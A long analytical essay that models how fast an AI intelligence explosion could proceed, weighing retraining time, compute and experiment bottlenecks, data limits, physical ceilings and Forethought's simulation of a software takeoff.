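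Faster progress would give developers a reason to reverse the trend toward longer training runs. If a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date, starting earlier allows a longer run but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves effective compute proportional to L·exp(−gL), which is largest when L is 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

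By this formula, a run should never last more than about 1.44 doubling times. The limit would be about six weeks if efficiency doubled every month, and 35 hours if it doubled every day. Generation times would then fall along with doubling times, as a singularity requires.

But developers may have a reason to shorten training without being able to do it. On the same chips, a 2.4-hour run does about 1/900 as much computation as a three-month run. To train an equally good model in that time, developers would need nearly ten doublings of training efficiency, about as many as the whole takeoff was supposed to contain. They would also have to split the work among chips well enough to finish it that quickly.

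### How much retraining slows the acceleration

Using his median assumptions, Davidson estimates in the Forethought note that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To speed up the whole loop, developers must also halve retraining time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. The pace therefore doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

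If the percentage growth rate doubles after every N doublings of A, the growth exponent p is 1 + 1/N. Retraining therefore lowers p from 1.2 to about 1.17. If the first doubling takes a year, the last day then begins after about 70 doublings instead of 57, so software has to improve by another factor of about 10,000 before the last day starts.

Retraining has a larger effect on the most explosive scenarios. If the pace would double with every doubling of software without retraining, it takes two doublings of software to double the pace with retraining, and p falls from 2 to 1.5. In the earlier table, that change raises the growth before the last day from 730-fold to 1.6 million-fold.

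Davidson also simulated a company that had just automated all its AI research and was improving its algorithms about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The company divided its compute equally between looking for better algorithms and training its model. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
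|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long in this simulation, instead of 20% longer, because the company has not shortened its training runs in advance. A company that automated its research gradually would probably have shortened them already. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when AI takes over the research, but much more plausible if training takes a month or less.

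The simulation probably understates the obstacle that Ord describes. In the simulation, the company trains its model continuously, and any extra training immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. Because there is no minimum generation time, the simulated software can still reach infinity. It could not do so if every new model needed a training run of at least some fixed length. But the simulation also leaves out improvements that require no retraining, and Davidson thinks these could allow a very fast takeoff.

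### Improvements that need no retraining

Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could avoid long training runs by fine-tuning existing models, improving prompts and surrounding programs, or learning to modify parts of a model directly. They might even abandon training and design systems explicitly, as programmers tried to do in the early decades of AI. If long training runs held up progress, everyone involved would have a strong incentive to look for such methods.

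Ord replies that the fastest loops improve only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research. He imagines an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns the program that directs its work. Each round might take seconds, and the first few might help, but he thinks the gains would soon run out because the underlying model stays the same.

Under his theorem, a singularity needs a loop that satisfies both the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. Rewriting the surrounding program could satisfy the first but would fail the second. Retraining the model might satisfy the boundlessness condition but fail the Zeno condition, because each run takes a minimum amount of time. Methods for editing a model directly might satisfy both, but nobody has shown that they can produce gains without limit.

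This is a good argument against a singularity, but a weaker one against dramatic progress within a day. Eth and Davidson attribute some fivefold gains to work after the main training. Four of these would multiply to 625-fold, more than nine doublings, if they compounded fully and applied to research as a whole, though both are big assumptions. Still, a newly trained model could offer many quick gains at once, so a burst of progress in the days after training seems more plausible than a steady series of two-hour generations.

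Even a round in which an AI only rewrites its own instructions would often take longer than seconds. The AI can do the rewriting almost instantly, but testing whether the new version is better at day-long research projects may take a day. Shorter tests would speed this up only if their results predicted performance on the longer projects.

Ord offers no data on how soon the fast loops run out of gains, so this part of his case is a judgement. Researchers could test it fairly easily by keeping a model fixed and letting it improve the programs around it for many rounds.

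### A faster exponential instead of a singularity

Ord thinks generation times will probably fall a long way and then stop falling, because every kind of improvement needs some minimum amount of time. What happens next depends on how much each round achieves. If every round adds the same amount, growth becomes a straight line. If every round multiplies A by the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth becomes exponential at a much faster rate than before. He sketches the following path:

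0. Humans do the research, and A grows exponentially at today's pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises.
2. The rounds reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially at machine speed.
3. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Growth is faster than exponential only while the rounds are getting shorter. A hyperbola might fit that period well, but the fit gets worse towards the end, as the growth rate starts to level off. Anyone who extrapolated the hyperbola would predict a singularity just as the acceleration was ending.

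On this path, the length of a takeoff depends mainly on the minimum generation time. If A doubles every round and a round can't take less than a week, a thousandfold gain takes ten weeks. If the minimum is a day, the same gain takes ten days. A takeoff within a day is possible without a singularity only if the minimum is 2.4 hours or less and the ceiling is at least a thousand times higher than the starting point.

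Ord does not think exponential progress at machine speed would be safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still have to deal with ten years of progress every year.

His path is exponential only if each round also brings the same proportional gain. More capable AI might gain more per round, as in the example with A + A². Growth would then stay faster than exponential even after the rounds stopped getting shorter.

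### What a fixed delay does to the curve

Jones's model of research can show how large that effect might be. In October 2026, Li and colleagues added a delay to the model, so that an improvement helps with research only after a fixed deployment time D:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t−D))^λ

Here c and k are constants. The AI workforce depends on A as it was D ago, whereas the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on A now. Li and colleagues prove that A then stays finite on every date, whatever the value of r. Writing B for A^β turns the equation into

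dB/dt = C·B(t−D)^r

where C is another constant. During the first stretch of length D, the right-hand side depends only on what happened before the start, so B can grow by only a finite amount. The same is then true of the next stretch, and of every one after it.

If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. The logarithm of A, which is roughly its number of digits, eventually multiplies by r in each period D. With a delay D of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months.

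In the researchers' illustration without a delay, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months. If there is a three-month delay, the initial growth rate is the same, and A was constant for the three months before the start, A rises only about tenfold by that date and about 50-fold after two years. Exponential growth at the initial rate would give 13-fold and 40-fold increases over the same periods, so for two years growth with the delay is hard to tell apart from an ordinary exponential.

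The result also holds when improvements arrive at random. During any period of length D, their arrival rate stays below some finite limit, so only a finite number can arrive. Li and colleagues have not proved that the random version grows at the same long-run rate as the smooth one.

Their proof does not cover a system in which some improvements also feed back instantly, as changes to the programs around a model almost do. It requires a fixed delay, and Ord shows that a singularity is possible again if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough.

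Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derived the same speed limit by tracking how a small extra gain in capability, measured on a logarithmic scale, changes as it passes through the research loop. The gain grows if the help it gives to later research outweighs the rising difficulty of that research. He calls the ratio of these two effects R, which equals r in Jones's model. More researchers or more compute make the gain grow faster, but its growth rate can never exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time one pass through the loop takes. This limit is also the long-run growth rate of log A in the model with a delay.

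With R at 1.386, log A would double in a day only if each loop took about 11 hours or less. Such a doubling would, for example, take AI from 32 times its starting level to about 1,000 times. The 11 hours would have to cover everything between finding an improvement and using it in research, including training, testing and any human review. Burtsev notes that review, safe execution and the capacity to run experiments may become tighter constraints as AI produces more ideas, so that a smaller share of the potential gains reaches the next system.

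## How the supply of chips, experiments and data limits the pace

A takeoff that lasts hours has to run on chips that already exist, because new ones take far too long to arrive. The times vary a good deal from project to project, but these are typical orders of magnitude:

| Step | Rough time today |
|---|---|
| Designing a new AI chip | Two to three years |
| Making the chip, from blank silicon to finished product | Four to six months |
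| Building and equipping a chip factory | Three to five years |
| Connecting a large data centre to the power grid | One to several years |

Even if AI made each of these 100 times shorter, they would all still take more than a day. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, which is growth of only about 0.3% a day. A developer could rent chips that other companies now use, but that wouldn't increase the world's total.

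### Slower loops through chips and robots

AI already helps design chips, so better AI can lead to better chips, which then run more AI. But faster design doesn't speed up manufacturing. If AI cut a two-year design project to a day, the finished chips would still arrive months later.

In another loop, AI earns money that buys more chips. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a chip costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of a human professional, so it could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Its owner would want to spend the profit on more chips. Something like this may already be happening, since the leading AI companies' compute grows three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that these companies still fund their spending largely with investors' money, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as AI's earnings. It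 also depends on local politics. Opposition from residents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Investment in chips has brought very high returns, but over decades. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold, or nearly five doublings for each doubling of investment.

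Robots could eventually build the factories and power plants too. 80,000 Hours estimate that the world's car factories, if converted, might produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. They also cite a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30% a year, doubling it about every two years and eight months. Growth could become much faster if the robots also improved the technology. The ultimate limit would be how long a full set of factories, chips and robots takes to build another. Nobody knows how short that time could get. 80,000 Hours point out that fruit flies copy themselves, brain included, in about a week, but even that is too long for a takeoff within a day.

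### What extra researchers can do with the same chips

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, usually by training one small model with the new idea and another without it, then comparing the two. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for the final training of models it released. Most of the rest was used for experiments. If automation supplies a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might end up waiting for an experiment to finish.

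Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Let L be research labour and K the compute available for experiments, and set both to 1 today. Research effort F is then

F = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The two halves give labour and compute equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

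F = 2KL/(K + L)

With K fixed at 1, ten times as much labour raises F to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and unlimited labour only doubles it. A project that spends half its time on thinking and half on computing is limited in the same way, because it still needs the computing time even if the thinking becomes instant.

By the same formula, unlimited chips with today's researchers would also only double the pace. A higher σ gives a very different result. In the table, the pace of software progress is proportional to F, which assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

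| Elasticity of substitution σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace on today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |

Ten doublings of software efficiency in a day would require an average pace almost 1,400 times that of one doubling every 4.5 months. If the elasticity, σ, is below about 0.91, no amount of labour could achieve this on today's compute. If σ is 1, it would take nearly two million times today's research labour. If σ is 2.58, it would take about 4,200 times, which is within the range that Chan and colleagues think a single developer's chips could supply after full automation. Whether an overnight switch to AI researchers makes a one-day takeoff conceivable can therefore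 depend on the elasticity.

The value of σ also affects whether growth can be hyperbolic at all. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for this when the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to be greater than 1, as usual. If σ is 1 and compute has half the weight, r has to be greater than 2, because doubling the labour raises research effort by only 41%. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops rising, and growth can explode only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

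### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. The more compute per employee companies buy in response to such a change, the more easily each input can replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured compute as raw calculation, which implies that labour could easily replace compute. But leading models grew enormously over those years, and an experiment large enough to be informative in 2016 might have revealed little in 2024. They therefore also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments, which are comparable in size to training a leading model. These experiments became more expensive even as calculation got cheaper. Using this measure, they estimated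 σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. The data contained only 27 yearly observations across all the companies, and the headcounts included staff who do no research. The largest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which makes it hard to learn from the data how companies trade off researchers against experiments.

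The higher estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Another method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, which would limit the pace to about 270 times today's.

Figures from the wider economy are lower still. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. Other economic estimates imply limits between about 2 and 100 times. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists usually measure σ while the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but automation could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. Their figures cover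 the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. Substitution also tends to be easier in the long run, once firms have reorganised their work, and AI researchers might reorganise theirs in days or weeks.

More recent work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest an experiment in which companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI takes over research tasks, leaves bottlenecks in experimental and training compute to future research.

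OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, one sign that companies now value AI labour more highly relative to experiments. The starting share must have been 1% or less, so this growth doesn't show how far the shift can go before a lack of experiments slows progress. Whitfill has suggested that σ might fall over time. An explosion could then begin while labour still substitutes well for compute, and fizzle out once σ drops below 1.

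### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Researchers run experiments to get information, and AI might get far more of it from each chip. One way is to choose experiments better, by predicting which ideas will fail and stopping unpromising runs early. In the example with σ at 0.5, if better choices made every hour of compute four times as informative, the limit on the pace would rise from 2 to 8 times. This gain is substantial but eventually runs out, because even a perfectly chosen experiment needs compute to run.

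Smaller experiments would also stretch the supply of chips. If a test on a model a thousandth the size of a leading one is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though they may learn little from them about what works at ever larger scales. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed saving, however large, does not remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

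The strongest reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. When σ is 0.5, ten times the labour alone raises the pace by only 82%, but ten times the labour and ten times the experiments together raise it tenfold.

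This works only if experiments with models of a given ability remain useful. If each advance has to be tested on a model as large as the newest one, better algorithms don't help, because developers will use the same efficiency gain to make the newest model more capable. Forethought responds that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, but not against a milder one, because the number of researchers also rose and might have made up for the loss.

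Some algorithms also need large amounts of compute to be worth having. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, ability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T)·T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C tenfold, but raising A further has no effect until more chips arrive. A software explosion would then stall no matter how many good ideas the AI researchers had. But developers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected to have more compute each year. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have strong reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

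In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson concludes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is most likely between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. He bases this range largely on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible. If σ is in this range, limited compute slows progress little while AI labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution, but slows it a lot once AI labour reaches 100,000 times. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. On the evidence so far, limited compute could prevent a one-day takeoff, but no one has shown that it would.

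### Whether a data centre can learn about the world

An isolated company could also run out of things to learn from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have little for it to practise on outside fields such as programming. Programming leaves a record of the work itself, the code, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to do the job. Most other work leaves only descriptions. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can read plenty of advice on negotiation, for example, without seeing what each move in a real negotiation led to.

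The usual answer is that better algorithms will learn more from less data, as people do. Reed replies that many tasks have no relevant data, so even an algorithm that learns a thousand times as much from each example would have nothing to learn from. He also doubts that simulations can supply the data, because AI researchers can't build a good simulation of a task unless they already know what success at it looks like. In a market, success depends on what millions of people want, and they may not decide that until someone offers them the product.

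An isolated AI could still raise its scores on the tests it has. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. An AI that tried to improve its successor's skill at running a company would face the same problem with a worse test. Its scores might rise hyperbolically while its ability outside the laboratory hardly changed.

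Perhaps the system could develop an extremely good method of learning and then pick up each skill within hours of encountering it, rather than master everything in advance. Reed doubts that researchers could tell whether such a method was any good without trying it on a wide range of real problems.

Reed's claim about missing data is weaker, and he himself describes it as partly a guess. A company could hold back records of real events and test its AI on them, for example by asking it to predict the results of drug trials it has never seen. Mathematics, programming, games and old scientific data might together be varied enough to reveal a better way of learning. AI companies also get new problems from their customers every day. Reed makes a good case that skill at AI research doesn't have to bring skill at everything else, but not that every important skill requires years of practice in the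 world.

Data could limit progress even without isolation. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. Humans may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that have overtaken them.

### Fields where a computer can check the answer

In mathematics and programming, AI can produce its own data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields like these, partly because it doesn't have to wait for people or physical events. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

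AI research shares some of these advantages. An AI can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new version learns faster. The self-improvement loop could therefore have plenty of data even if data on medicine or politics were scarce. Cunningham and colleagues' model separates "narrow" ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from "broad" ability, which is useful in the wider economy. In the model, whether the loop can sustain itself depends only on narrow ability, so software efficiency could accelerate without broad ability accelerating similarly. Such a system would not be a superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues use the term.

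Automatic checking doesn't cover all of AI research, however. A program can quickly measure whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new model design is better may take a long and expensive experiment. If half the cost of training comes from a part that AI can easily improve and half from a part that it can't, eliminating the first half entirely would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining part.

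### Which limits bind in a day, a year or decades

| Limit | Within a day | Within a year | Over decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Practically fixed | More than triples at the current pace | Could grow enormously |
| Experiments | Only short ones can finish | Most can finish, but chips still limit how many run | More chips allow far more |
| Data from outside | Instant reactions from users | Sales, repeated laboratory tests, many business decisions | Long medical trials and the effects of policies |

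Within a day, the stock of chips is a hard limit on progress, and a shortage of experiments is also a limit unless short, small ones are informative enough. A lack of outside data is less of an obstacle to a burst of progress in mathematics or code, but it is a serious obstacle to reaching superintelligence, because the system would have to become better than experts at work whose results take months to appear.

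These limits would loosen over a year but not disappear. If compute grows 3.3-fold in that time and σ is 0.5, the highest possible pace rises from 2 times today's pace to 6.6 times. That would be a large acceleration, but still about 200 times too slow for ten doublings in a day. New factories would contribute little within the year unless construction had already begun.

Over decades, companies can build factories and power plants, and slow experiments can finish. The supply of chips then becomes part of the feedback loop, and the remaining limits are energy, materials and the physics of computing.

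## How far improvement can go before it reaches a ceiling

Better software and better chips can both make AI more capable, but neither can do so forever. Growth might run into a ceiling, a level of ability that AI cannot pass, or a speed limit, which restricts how quickly ability can rise. A minimum time for each round of improvement is a speed limit, so it could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. A low ceiling could prevent it however fast AI improved, while a high enough ceiling would still let AI become superintelligent in a day before its growth stopped.

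### How a hyperbola turns into an S-curve

Ord represents a ceiling on ability A by subtracting a damping term from the growth equation. The term is close to zero at first, but it rises faster than the growth term and eventually cancels it. With a growth exponent p of 2, a simple version is

dA/dt = k·A² − k·A³/M

where M is the ceiling. When A is 1% of M, damping removes 1% of the growth. When A is half of M, it removes half, and at M it removes all of it. The table follows a curve that starts at 1 and would reach infinity after two years if there were no damping.

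| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| One month before the two-year mark | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| One day before | 730 | 727 | 27 |
| One day after | (infinite) | Almost 1 million | 28 |

The higher ceiling hardly affects the claim about the last day. A rises from 727 to half a million in a day and 12 minutes before it starts to level off. The lower ceiling rules out such a burst, because even the fastest doubling takes about 20 days. A ceiling of M on ability also limits the pace, because in this equation the percentage growth rate can never exceed M/4 times its starting value.

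After a year, the curves are almost identical, so someone who measured A to within 2% could not tell whether the ceiling was 100 or a million, or whether there was one at all. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that the automation of real AI research has only just begun, and that nobody knows when frictions will start to slow progress.

Damping could occur because AI is close to the best possible design. Ord suggests that a system's growing size or complexity might also cause it, in which case improvement could stop far below that design. Jones's model of research leaves out both causes, so modellers have to add a ceiling separately.

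### What physics allows

Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits on any superintelligence, including the energy that computation requires and the speed of light. The best-known energy limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. When a computer erases a bit, resetting it to 0 whatever it was before, it must release at least this much heat:

E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

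For comparison, Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws roughly 1,000 watts and performs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers at its peak rating. At that rate, each operation uses about 5 × 10^−13 joules, which is about 170 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But a conventional chip discards many intermediate bits when it multiplies two numbers. If it erases 1,000 bits per operation, which is only a plausible round number, the gap shrinks to about 170,000-fold, or 17 doublings of energy efficiency. If it could somehow erase only one bit per operation, the gap would be 27 doublings.

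This calculation counts all the chip's power, including the power used to move data, and assumes the chip always runs at peak speed. Real chips usually do less useful work per joule, so they are further from the limit. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. A computer that could run its steps backwards, and so never discarded information, could in principle use less energy, though nobody has built a practical one.

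A computer's energy also limits its speed. In 1998 the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states a second, where h is Planck's constant. One joule therefore allows about 6 × 10^33 state changes a second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer, counting all the energy in its mass, and got a maximum of about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. That is more than 30 orders of magnitude above today's chips, but Lloyd's computer would be a plasma at around a billion degrees, so the figure is a poor guide to what engineers could build.

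No signal can travel faster than light, so a message needs at least a millionth of a second to cross a 300-metre data centre and about a fifteenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth. These delays don't rule out a takeoff within a day, since even computers on opposite sides of the planet could exchange over a million messages in that time, one after another. But they do rule out the final part of the hyperbola. If p is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the 46th takes just under a millionth of a second, so it would end before a signal could cross the data centre.

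Intelligence itself also has a theoretical ceiling. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical agent that earns the highest possible average reward across all the tasks a computer could set, with more weight on simpler tasks. No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it, but the crudest approximations need rapidly growing amounts of compute for each further step. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments, could lose a game to an opponent with a big enough advantage, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.

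Physical limits therefore rule out infinite improvement but still allow enormous gains. These limits apply to hardware, which can barely change during a takeoff that lasts hours. A takeoff that fast would depend on how much better the software for existing chips could get, and physics hardly constrains that.

### Lower ceilings that AI may reach first

The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, as Forethought assumes, it uses 25 times less energy per operation than the chip above. Raw calculation may not be the main constraint. As models grow, chips can spend most of their time moving data between memory and processors, and faster arithmetic then achieves little. A software intelligence explosion would also have to run on chips designed for earlier algorithms.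 Evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and learning method to each other, but AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could change only the software.

The type of algorithm may impose another ceiling. Genewein and colleagues explain that every practical learning system has built-in assumptions that narrow its search for solutions. These assumptions let it learn from less data, but they can also exclude the best solutions, which extra compute can't recover. Current models show a mild version of this, since their answers improve with more time to reason but soon level off.

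Researchers can escape this kind of ceiling by switching to a different type of algorithm. Progress would then follow a series of S-curves, which might look like a single long climb when viewed over a long period. Delays between one approach stalling and the next being found would matter much more to a takeoff measured in hours than to a slower one, because even a few weeks would be far too long.

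The data AI learns from could also limit it. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind proposed the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing inherits human concepts and can recombine them, but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. To illustrate this, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation.

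The example is suggestive, but nobody can test it because far too little text survives from before Newton. People who started with only the science of that time did eventually arrive at relativity, but they had two centuries of observations and experiments to help them. This suggests that the obstacle is a lack of evidence as much as a defect in how AI thinks. If new concepts have to be tested against the physical world, AI might invent theories at digital speed and still have to wait for a chemical reaction or a telescope observation. Over decades that would slow progress, but within a day it would be a ceiling, because AI could go no further than existing data allowed.

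Even if each AI system reaches a ceiling, many systems working together might exceed it. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would not amount to superintelligence. They leave open which problems such a group could divide up.

### Forethought's simulation

The most detailed attempt to put a number on the ceiling for software is the simulation that Davidson and Houlden published through Forethought in August 2025. It starts when AI takes over all the research at one company, with each human researcher giving way to 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays fixed. Each run draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

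| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Rise in the pace if research labour suddenly doubles | 11% | 23% | 52% |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The speed-up estimate rests largely on the opinions of a few researchers. Five of them estimated how much this amount of AI labour would accelerate software progress, and their answers averaged tenfold. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, the average was 28-fold. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

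Software initially doubles every three months divided by the speed-up. If doubling the research labour multiplies the pace by 2^q, the length of each doubling follows from the one before:

next doubling = current doubling × 2^(q·(1/r − 1))

The median values are 0.3 for q and 1.2 for r, so the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. After each doubling, the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r is zero when software reaches the ceiling. Progress therefore starts to slow when r falls below 1, well before software reaches the ceiling.

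Forethought estimated the room for improvement in two parts, starting with a comparison between AI and people. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of learning take about 10^24 operations. The first AI able to take over the research might need 10^28 operations for its training, or 10,000 times as many. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a gain of about four orders of magnitude, which Forethought widened to a range of two to six.

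It then estimated how far AI could improve on human learning:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Spending all the time on relevant material | At least 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
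| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The brain also learns from very little experience for its size, by the standards developers use for language models. By one calculation, fixing this imbalance could make learning about 30,000 times as efficient. All the gains together came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the categories might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the first part gives the final range of 6 to 16.

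Even the lower end of the range, 6 orders of magnitude, is a millionfold improvement. By comparison, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of about 100 over three years. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold each year, and at that rate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude correspond to 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

In 57% of the simulated cases, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the shares were 41% and 12%. Forethought advises rounding all of these percentages to one significant figure. The years of progress count software and compute combined. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of progress in one year means six years' worth of software progress. Results were similar when the simulation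 included retraining or a gradual handover to AI.

### How fast the simulated explosions become

These results measure progress over months, but the same formula also gives the length of the shortest doubling.

| Inputs | First doubling | Shortest doubling | Doublings before the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at their medians | 11 days | 10 days | 8 |
| r at 2.5, the rest at their medians | 11 days | 30 hours | 27 |
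| All at their upper bounds | 3 days | 12 seconds | 47 |

In the median case, software never doubles in less than about ten days. Even if r is 2.5, which Forethought considers typical of cases where progress accelerates, software never doubles within a day.

In the last row, software does improve explosively on the final day, doubling nearly 40 times in 24 hours after doubling eight or nine times in the first ten days. This requires the most favourable values for all four inputs at once. Like Davidson's simulation of retraining, this one also sets no minimum length for a round, but nothing can train, test or deploy a new system in 12 seconds.

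Less extreme combinations can also be very fast. By a rough calculation from the ranges above, about 3% of cases would reach a doubling time of 2.4 hours, the average pace needed for a thousandfold gain in a day. The chance of such a gain is probably lower, because the pace would have to last for ten doublings and each round of improvement would have to be short enough.

### The objection that the upper bounds are guesses

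One reader of the paper asked why a better learning algorithm should bring a 3-fold to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one. Known physical limits barely constrain the size of the gain. The reader also worried that 40 pages of equations and statistics would make people think the forecast rested on much more evidence than it did.

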